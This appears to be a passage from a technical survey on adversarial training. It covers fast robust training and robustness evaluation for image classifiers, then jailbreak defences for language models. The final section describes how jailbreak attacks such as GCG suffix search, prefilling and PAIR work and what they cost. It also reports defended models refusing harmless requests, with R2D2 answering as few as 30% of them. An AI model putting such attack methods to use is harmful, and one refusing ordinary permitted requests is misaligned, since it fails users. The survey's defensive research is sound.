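| Free adversarial training | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 1,979 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 5,612 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 2,647 s |
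| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 s |

LIET and FGSM-PGI came within about 0.6 points of PGD on all three datasets in less than 40% of the time PGD took. LIET also needs only slightly more memory than plain FGSM. N-FGSM is the natural choice for a developer who wants the shortest runs, since it gains nearly five points over the ordinary random start in almost the same time. Free adversarial training no longer looks attractive, because it took as long as single-step training and was less robust than N-FGSM on all three datasets.

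An average over three runs can hide one that collapsed. Random starts had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10. ELLE, which encourages a nearly linear loss surface, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3, so at least one run must have failed badly. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but among the worst on the other two datasets.

The benchmark's rules also make the failures look less severe. Plain FGSM scored 37.3%, although Pan found that it collapses around epoch 20 under the same protocol. Choosing the best checkpoint keeps a model from before the collapse. Weight averaging also helps, because the average of recent weights changes slowly even when the weights change suddenly. It raised PGD's result from 44.3% to 50.5% with almost no extra time, a larger gain than the difference between most of the fast methods. Developers should probably use both before trying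 anything more elaborate.

### SORA and harder datasets

All three benchmark datasets contain everyday photographs, and some remedies work much worse on other kinds of data. Teymourian and colleagues tested them on PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images whose classes look more alike than those of CIFAR-10. They also propose SORA, a method that changes the attack step size during training.

SORA approximates the loss along the direction $p=\operatorname{sign}(g)$ by a parabola:

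$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp$$

Here $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the surface curves downward, this approximation has a maximum at $\alpha^*=-\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$, and a longer step would overshoot it. Computing $H$ would take too long, but the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image already shows how much the slope has changed. Substituting $g'\approx g+\alpha Hp$ gives

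$$\alpha^*=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-p^{\top}g'/\|g\|_1}\right)$$

with a small constant $\alpha_0$. If the slope hasn't decreased, SORA uses the largest permitted step. It takes $g'$ from the weight updates on earlier batches and averages over them, so the calculation needs no extra pass. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and $\alpha^*$.

The table shows accuracy on PathMNIST under AutoAttack for four network architectures. ATAS extends ATTA by also adapting the step size.

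| Training method | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28 | SENet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 19.0% |
| GradAlign | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| ATAS | 0.9% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Free adversarial training | 31.6% | 25.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ELLE | 34.6% | 36.2% | 18.6% | 39.9% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 38.9% | 31.7% | 34.8% |
| PGD-2 | 40.8% | 42.4% | 38.7% | 43.5% |
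| PGD-10 | 50.7% | 48.4% | 49.5% | 47.0% |

N-FGSM and GradAlign, which do well on CIFAR-10, failed almost completely on three of the four networks. ATAS failed on all four, so building on ATTA's idea was not enough here. SORA did not collapse on any network, and Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for it throughout. ELLE beat SORA by five points on SENet-18, but its accuracy on WideResNet-28 was the same with and without attacks, which suggests that it predicted the same class for every image.

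The most useful comparison for a developer is probably with PGD-2, which takes three passes per example instead of SORA's two. PGD-2 was three to nine points more robust than SORA on every network, with slightly lower clean accuracy, and PGD-10 was better still. On an unfamiliar dataset, adding a second attack step may be a better use of compute than refining a single step.

The test results are also evidence against part of the explanation for SORA's success. On PreActResNet-18, fixing the step size instead of adapting it cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random variation between pixels lowered it only to 45.35%. Adapting the step size seems to matter much more than varying it randomly between pixels, although epsilon overfitting was supposed to result from too little variety.

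On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the largest step, so its adaptive rule had little effect. The rule mattered more on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with higher-resolution images than CIFAR-10. SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.56%, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 0.00% for plain FGSM. Its clean accuracy was 57.26%, compared with 49.38% for N-FGSM. These figures come from a single run of SORA.

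Vision transformers seem less likely to collapse. A small one trained on CIFAR-10 reached 21.9% with plain FGSM and 22.2% with PGD-2. On PathMNIST, however, the same kind of network kept only 8.0% after FGSM training, compared with 43.1% after PGD-2, so transformers still need to be checked for collapse.

Total compute should include tuning. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods and found none that worked well on PathMNIST without losing accuracy on other datasets. A single-step run takes two passes per example and a PGD-10 run takes 11, so six full single-step runs to find good settings use more compute than one PGD-10 run. Two such runs use more than one PGD-2 run, which takes three passes per example.

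### Resetting the weights when they drift

Most of these remedies change the attack or the loss. Pan looks at the weights instead and argues that training cannot detect the collapse because it hardly affects the training loss. The evidence comes from retraining a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saving two sets of weights every 100 batches, the current ones and a running average:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

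This average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. Between two saved checkpoints, the current model's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged model's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. After the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared along this line, while the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%. Because the loss is nearly flat in this direction, gradient descent does little to push the weights back once they have drifted. This also fits the variety of remedies that work, since a small change to the attack or the loss may be enough to create a slope.

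The proposed fix is to copy the averaged weights back into the model whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight points below its best value so far. The largest dip over 600 healthy epochs was 6.5 points, while the first epoch of every observed collapse had a dip of at least 9.6. In one run with a threshold of eight points, the model recovered and finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the model finished with 7.94%.

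The reset adds no passes if the developer already runs PGD-10 on a validation set. Pan combines the reset with a training method that is slower than most fast methods because it also needs the model's outputs on clean images. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD. The combination reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, level with PGD, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above PGD.

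The evidence for the reset is weaker than these results suggest. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, but the reset triggered in only one of those four, and never on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

The reset also depends on the average staying robust, so it doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses robustness along with the weights. Without a limit, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Validation can also fail, as in one of Pan's runs, where validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

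## Testing whether the defence holds

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. An attack may fail only because its search was poor, so accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack. Stronger attacks lower this limit, and a developer can trust it more once strengthening the attack further stops changing it.

### Six tests in order

The first test in this table uses the attacker that training on transferred attacks is meant to stop, and the last uses one who knows the weights and has studied the defence. The pass counts are for one image and one network, so attacking an ensemble multiplies them by the number of sub-models.

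| Test | Example settings | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out source models | Ten steps on each of three models | 30 |
| Stronger transferred attacks | Ten steps, four models per step from a pool of 20 | 40 |
| Source model with the same defence | Ten steps on a second copy | 10, plus a training run |
| White-box PGD | 50 steps from five random starts | 250 |
| AutoAttack | Standard settings | About 4,400 if every attack fails |
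| Adaptive attack | 100 steps toward each of nine classes, five starts | 4,500, plus an expert's time |

One epoch of PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 takes 550,000 passes. If half of the test images resist every attack, running AutoAttack on 1,000 images takes roughly as much computation as four epochs of this training, and running it on the full test set of 10,000 takes as much as 40, so it makes sense to use a few hundred images during development and the full set at the end. With 1,000 images, a measured accuracy near 50% can be off by about three points in either direction by chance.

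The held-out source models should not be used in training or in choosing the training sources. PubDef's selection procedure does not fully follow this rule, because it compares candidate sources using the same public models that appear in the final test. The comparison led to very few replacements, so the effect is probably small.

An image should count as correct only if the model classifies every attacked version of it correctly, as in the DVERGE tests by Yang and colleagues, which use 30 versions of each image. *TRS* follows the same rule but uses 18 versions, all made with PGD, so its test is probably somewhat easier. The developer can store the attacked images and reuse them to test every new version of the defence.

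A defence may pass the first test only because the attacks are weak. The second test should use stronger attacks than training did, including ensemble attacks and attacks generated on source architectures that were missing from training. This test still covers only attacks researchers have already invented.

For the third test, the developer trains a second copy of the defence, generates attacks on it, and tries them on the original. Such attacks more than halved the accuracy of a three-member DVERGE ensemble. A developer who already trains several copies to measure the variation between runs can generate the attacks on one of those, without extra training.

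White-box PGD needs enough steps to converge, and the simplest check is to take many more steps and see whether accuracy falls. When Yang and colleagues went from 50 steps to 1,000, DVERGE's accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, so 50 steps were enough. Low white-box accuracy doesn't refute a defence that promises protection only against transferred attacks, but the developer can learn from it how much the defence depends on keeping the weights secret.

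### Signs of gradient masking

A white-box attacker can use any perturbation that a transfer attacker can find, so the best white-box attack is at least as successful as any transferred one. If transferred attacks succeed more often in a test, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, and gradient masking is a likely reason.

The Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues trained on single-step attacks in 2017 shows this sign. It made errors on 21.4% of images under its own single-step attack and on 31.0% when the same kind of attack came from Inception v4. A fair comparison uses the same images, budget and scoring for both attacks. Scoring the model on the worst of 30 transferred attacks may produce more errors than a single white-box run simply because there were more attempts. Starting the white-box attack from the transferred perturbations is a useful follow-up because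 it guarantees that the white-box attack does at least as well.

There are several other warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- A random search that uses no gradients succeeds more often than PGD.
- Accuracy changes sharply with the step size or the starting point.
- Accuracy stays well above guessing when the perturbation budget is very large.

The last sign is easy to check. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give every image the same answer, which is right for only 10% of images in a balanced set of ten classes. Any higher accuracy means the attack failed to find a perturbation that is known to exist.

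A model can fail without showing any of these signs, so their absence is not evidence of robustness.

### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack because researchers often tested defences with badly tuned attacks. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the resulting probability, the cross-entropy gradient is

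$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is extremely confident in the correct class $y$, its probability $p_y$ rounds to one and the other probabilities round to zero. The gradient then becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the model's decisions. Croce and Hein found that nearly all gradient values were zero in one published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing its scores by a constant made the same PGD attack much more effective.

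Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio, cancels the scale of the scores:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The value becomes positive only when the model misclassifies the image.

They also made the step size adjust automatically. Their version of PGD, called APGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. At set points it checks whether at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss, and whether the best loss found so far has improved. If progress is poor, it halves the step and returns to the best point.

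In tests on 43 models, the new loss strengthened the attack more than the change in step size did. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
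- APGD with a targeted form of the new loss, for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also for 100 steps toward each of nine classes.
- Square, a random search, with 5,000 queries.

The first three take about 1,900 passes. The 5,000 queries need no gradients, so they take about as much computation as another 2,500 passes, which gives the total of 4,400 in the table.

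Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack. For all but two models, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack and describes it as a popular benchmark.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) ran automatically built combinations of attacks on 45 leading defences and found lower robust accuracy than the best earlier evaluation for 29 of them. A good AutoAttack score rules out many ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't replace testing with an attack designed for the defence.

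### Adaptive attacks on ensemble defences

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence's design and code, looks for the part that obstructs the search for adversarial examples, and changes the loss or the attack to get around it. For example, if a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws, which multiplies the number of passes through the network. If a second network cleans the image first, the attacker should compute gradients through both networks.

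In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, although almost all the papers proposing those defences had already included adaptive attacks. Three of the defences were ensembles.

The first was ADP, which rewards sub-models for giving different scores to the wrong classes. Its paper reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against small perturbations of at most 0.01. The 2020 evaluation strengthened the attack one change at a time.

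| Attack on ADP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The different attack repeated | 0% |

The original attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so from a random start near one edge of the allowed range it could not reach the opposite edge. This probably explains much of the gain from larger steps. The other attack, B&B, starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary toward the original.

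Nearly all of ADP's apparent robustness disappeared under ordinary PGD. Three attempts of 250 steps each take 750 passes per image through the ensemble, so attacking 1,000 images takes less computation than one and a half epochs of PGD-10 training on the same ensemble. The original paper also had a warning sign, since it reported that ADP without adversarial training was more robust than a leading adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02 (30.4% against 27.8%).

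The second ensemble gave each class a binary code and trained each network to predict one digit. If a few networks made mistakes, the remaining digits were supposed to identify the class. The reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no defence should beat guessing. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable chain of operations that combined the networks' outputs. Removing this chain from the attack's gradient computation and changing the loss cut accuracy to below 20%. Attacking toward each wrong class from five starting points then cut accuracy to below 5%.

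The third ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. The attackers averaged the three networks' probabilities to get a usable gradient, then ran PGD for 100 steps. Averaging doesn't exactly match a majority vote, but accuracy still fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031.

Other studies reached similar conclusions with different ensembles. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining weak defences gave little more protection than using them individually when the attacks took the combination into account. *CARE* (2024) tested ensembles on four security datasets. One attack completely defeated a single decision tree but succeeded only 50.85% of the time against an ensemble of trees. Under two other attacks, every ensemble except one made of deep networks failed at least 96% of the time. A developer who ran only the first attack would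 have overestimated the tree ensemble's protection.

### AutoAttack results for DVERGE and similar ensembles

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) compared several ensemble methods under the same attacks. Each ensemble had eight ResNet-20 networks, and the perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They combined the sub-models' outputs either by averaging them or by taking the highest probability any sub-model gave to each class. CLDL penalises sub-models for having similar predictions and gradients.

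| Method | Clean accuracy, average | PGD-20, average | AutoAttack, average | PGD-20, maximum | AutoAttack, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.2% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| GAL | 80.9% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 32.0% | 9.3% |
| ADP | 82.1% | 39.6% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 27.7% |
| CLDL | 84.2% | 45.3% | 37.0% | 39.3% | 15.3% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 41.4% | 39.2% | 41.1% | 35.2% |

CLDL was the most robust under PGD, but DVERGE was ahead under AutoAttack. PGD was particularly misleading when the ensembles combined their outputs by taking the maximum. In that setting, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered GAL's accuracy from 32.0% to 9.3% and CLDL's from 39.3% to 15.3%. A developer who changes how an ensemble combines its outputs therefore needs to test it again.

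DVERGE's 39.2% probably includes the effect of adversarial training. In the DVERGE paper, an eight-member ensemble had 91.1% clean accuracy and 10.7% white-box accuracy at a budget of 0.03. Adding adversarial training changed these to 85.0% and 40.8%, close to the 85.1% and 41.4% that Deng and Mu measured. The same probably applies to ADP and GAL, which had only 2.5% and 0.9% white-box accuracy without adversarial training.

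Adversarial training alone reached 48.9% in the DVERGE paper, under a stronger version of PGD than Deng and Mu used. The budgets differ slightly, but the gap suggests that adding these diversity methods lowered white-box robustness. The 2020 evaluation found that many combinations of other defences with adversarial training were also less robust than adversarial training alone.

The TRS result doesn't directly contradict the 50.5% in its original paper, because that test used a perturbation budget of 0.01. But it does mean that good results at a small budget are little evidence of how a defence will perform at the usual one.

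Deng and Mu also tested their own improvement, which trains sub-models on attacks against the whole ensemble. It raised ADP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.5% to 40.4%, but DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. Deng and Mu did not develop the older methods, so their figures for those methods are independent, although they used them as baselines for a competing method.

### How a defence against weak transferred attacks ages

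Ensemble adversarial training looked strong against the transferred attacks of 2017. The most effective of them caused an error rate of 33.4% on an Inception v3 trained with three fixed sources and 27.0% on an Inception ResNet v2. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested Selective Ensemble Attack on two networks of the same types. The table gives its success rates, with an undefended Inception v4 for comparison.

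| Transferred attack | Defended Inception v3 | Defended Inception ResNet v2 | Undefended Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, four fixed sources | 78.3% | 69.1% | 89.7% |
| Momentum, four drawn per step from 20 | 93.6% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| PGN, four fixed sources | 95.2% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| PGN, four drawn per step from 20 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 98.2% |

The error rates of 33% in 2017 and 94% in 2025 come from different tests. The 2017 evaluation used 10,000 random test images and counted as errors any images that the networks misclassified even without an attack. The 2025 evaluation used 1,000 images that all its models classified correctly before any attack. The attack budgets were almost identical, at 16 brightness levels.

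Because the tests used different images, the comparison probably understates the decline. The defended networks already misclassified 24.2% and 20.2% of clean images, so the most damaging 2017 attacks raised their error rates by only about nine and seven points. Images that every model classifies correctly should also be easier than average, which would make the newer attacks less likely to succeed.

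The attacks changed as well. The 2017 tests used at most three source models at once, and single-step attacks were the strongest. The 2025 attack took ten steps with momentum and used a pool of 20 models. The choice of source models may also matter a lot. In a smaller experiment from the 2025 paper, a momentum attack using four source models fooled the same two networks only 41.9% and 27.7% of the time. Measuring fairly how the defence has aged would require running the old and new attacks on the same images and networks.

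The comparison with Inception v4 avoids the problem of different images. Under the momentum attack on four fixed sources, the defended Inception v3 had an 11-point advantage over Inception v4. When the attack drew its sources from the larger pool, the advantage shrank to four points. The architectures differ, so these gaps are only approximate, but little protection seems to remain.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggests that some defences weaken much faster than others as attacks improve. They generated attacks on a single ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. HGD, the denoising method that won the 2017 competition, made errors on 5.9% of images under a plain ten-step attack, 47.5% with variance tuning and 73.6% under a newer attack called GRA. An adversarially trained model had error rates of 39.7%, 41.9% and 49.7% under the same three attacks, so it was far worse than HGD against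 the weakest attack but far better against the strongest. A developer who relies on protection against transferred attacks should therefore repeat the second test whenever much stronger attacks appear.

### Comparing the cost fairly

Training costs are comparable only if the developer runs both methods on the same hardware, with equally optimised code, and reports the following:

- **Total passes.** These include training the source models, generating attacks, pre-training, and searching for good settings.
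- **Epochs.** The report should also give the rule for stopping, because a shorter schedule can look like a faster attack.
- **Peak memory.** This determines whether a method fits on the available accelerator and how large its batches can be.
- **Accuracy.** Clean and robust accuracy should come from the same images, with the same budget and the same strong attack.

Including the training of the source models can change which defence takes less computation. On CIFAR-10, PubDef takes about 560 passes per training image over 200 epochs, while white-box adversarial training with PGD-10 takes 2,200. PubDef's four sources include two adversarially trained models. Training all four for 200 epochs, at the same size as the final model, would add about 4,800 passes per image. PubDef would then save computation only if at least three new models shared the sources. Developers can reasonably leave out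 this training if the sources are already available online, but they should report the omission.

The DVERGE paper reports enough data for a nearly complete example. Both methods in the table train three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 using one Titan Xp GPU.

| Item | Adversarial training | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 200 | 200 for pre-training, then 200 |
| Pre-training passes per image | 0 | 600 |
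| Main training passes per image | 6,600 | At most 7,200 |
| Total passes per image | 6,600 | At most 7,800 |
| Total time | 11.5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Peak memory | Not reported | Not reported |
| Clean accuracy | 77.2% | 91.3% |
| White-box accuracy, budget 0.03 | 48.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy under transferred attacks, budget 0.03 | 73.2% | 51.0% |

The white-box test is the strongest that the paper ran on both ensembles, but AutoAttack would be a better common standard.

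DVERGE is no faster to train than adversarial training. The paper lists 10.5 hours for DVERGE, slightly less than for adversarial training, but pre-training the sub-models takes another hour. For the same training time, the developer therefore chooses between DVERGE's higher clean accuracy and adversarial training's greater robustness at this budget.

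## Language models, where each attack costs far more

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer anyway. Adversarial training against jailbreaks uses the same min-max scheme as adversarial training on images but takes far more computation. A strong attack on a single prompt can need more than 10,000 times as many passes as PGD-10 on an image, each through a much larger network.

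### Why a text attack takes so many passes

PGD changes every pixel a little in the direction of the gradient. Language models read tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't adjust a token slightly and has to replace it with another one. Many attacks replace tokens in a suffix, a short string added after the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token suffixes, too many to try them all.

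Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used search method, uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would help the attack. The estimate is a linear approximation, as in FGSM, and is often wrong because swapping a token is a large change. GCG therefore tests hundreds of candidate suffixes on the model at every step and keeps the best one.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward and five backward computations for the shortened attack in a defence called R2D2. This matches five search steps with 513 forward computations each. A full attack often takes 500 steps:

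$$500\times 513=256{,}500\ \text{forward computations}$$

If a forward computation counts as half a pass, this is about 128,000 passes. Fine-tuning takes one pass per example, so one attack needs about as much computation as fine-tuning on 100,000 examples.

The measured times are shorter but still very long. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defences, reports 20 minutes for one GCG suffix against a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 GPU. *MixAT* (2025) estimates six days for 240 suffixes, or 36 minutes each. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for an entire training update on 64 examples, including generating a kind of attack that needs much less computation. A developer could make 375 such updates in the 20 minutes that GCG needs for one suffix.

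### Keeping a pool of attack strings

*HarmBench* introduced R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attack strings throughout training. At each update, it draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps on the current model, trains on the results and returns them to the pool. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

If $x$ is an attacked prompt, $t$ the harmful answer that the attack aims for and $r$ a refusal, the training loss is

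$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log f_\theta(r\mid x)+L_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $t$. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which helps to keep the model useful.

Like ATTA, the pool refines old attacks instead of starting again. The saving is larger here because five steps replace 500. Each string is selected about once every 22 updates, so a string that is never reset receives about 110 steps over the run's 500 updates.

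Even with this saving, training a 7-billion-parameter model took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Running a full 20-minute attack for each of the 4,000 draws from the pool would alone have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

Across three versions of GCG, an average of 5.9% of attacks succeeded against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite the request. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10, while a comparable model trained without R2D2 scored 6.5.

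MT-Bench did not detect a more serious loss of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when the request was a command, but complied when it was a polite question. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse the grammatical form. For the same reason, politely worded harmful requests got through. In *MixAT*'s tests, R2D2 answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless requests, while the undefended model answered all of them.

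Training on shorter suffixes could also save computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental work by Fu and colleagues in which training on short suffixes protected against quadratically longer ones.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so a developer can perturb them with ordinary gradient steps and skip the search over tokens. The CAT method of Xhonneux and colleagues does this for every token in a harmful prompt:

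$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the harmful answer and $\delta$ is the change to the embeddings, kept within a budget of 5% to 10% of their average size. Ten steps take ten passes. CAT then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation, and also trains it on harmless conversations. A related method, CAPO, does without those conversations and instead keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

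The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so no user could type them. The method therefore depends on robustness to these embeddings carrying over to real inputs. Some evidence suggests that it does. Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but without attacks did not improve robustness, and models with a higher loss under embedding attacks also had a higher loss under GCG. The correlation was 0.99, but the reported p-value implies that it covers only about four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on simplified linear transformers. It derives a bound on the risk from attacks on the input, and the bound shrinks as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

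The saving in computation is large, but estimates of it differ widely. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many forward and backward computations as CAPO. Their total assumes 2,000 updates and implies about 32 attack strings per update, while *HarmBench* gives 500 updates and eight strings. With those settings, the ratio is about 19 for CAPO and 44 for CAT. The measured times also support the lower ratios. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds per R2D2 update on one GPU. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, nearly seven times the 128 that the original run took. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a similar discrepancy in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. By their count, a related method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but it used only about 36 times fewer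 GPU-hours.

The robustness results are even less settled. On Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. *MixAT* reports almost the reverse, with 42.5% after CAT and 7.5% after R2D2. Both tests used only 40 harmful requests, and PAIR produces different prompts each time it runs. Repeating the attack on the same CAT model gave success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%, so a single run is poor evidence for ranking the two defences.

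Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single attack step, which reduces the number of passes per attacked prompt from eleven to two. Robustness was similar, but the loss of usefulness was slightly greater. Single-step training sometimes collapses in image classifiers, so a developer who uses it on a language model should also test the result with multi-step and text attacks.

### Perturbing hidden states

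Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors passed between a model's layers. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four roughly evenly spaced layers and used PGD to find perturbations that made a harmful answer more likely. They combined this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training, in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests without any attack. The combination needed nine times as many passes as refusal training alone.

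The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Prefilling attacks supply the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

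Refusal training produced most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, with a ninth of the passes. The perturbations then cut the remaining attack success rates by half or more, and only they helped against PAIR. The final model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests in this test.

Later tests were less favourable. *MixAT* counts the attacker as successful on a harmful request if the plain request or any of six attack methods gets a harmful answer. By this standard, attackers succeeded on 40.0% of requests against the released latent-trained Llama 3 model and 67.5% against a version retrained with the public code. The released model also answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set designed to detect excessive refusals, compared with 98.0% for the original model.

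The attack still takes much of the computation in latent training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* estimates that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of it, so training would be only three times faster even if the attack took no computation. The paper's method copies the target model, removes the 25% of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, computes the perturbation on this smaller source model, and applies it to the full model. This reduced computation per training step by about 20%, or 29.6% on average with a weight update that also takes less computation, but it moderately reduced robustness. The experiments covered text classifiers, so the reduction in computation may differ for models that write answers.

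### Mixing text attacks and embedding attacks

Embedding attacks search only near the original request's embeddings, and a rewritten request can have very different ones. MixAT therefore has a language model rephrase half of the harmful requests in persuasive terms, and adds embedding perturbations to the rephrased and the original requests. The rephrasing costs less than a dollar per training run.

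The table compares methods on Zephyr-7B. The costs are estimates based on GPU rental prices, and the last column shows the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Cost | GCG success | Rephrasing success | Any attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | $192 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
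| CAT | $20 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent training | $8 | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Rephrased requests only | $9 | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | $11 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | $80 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

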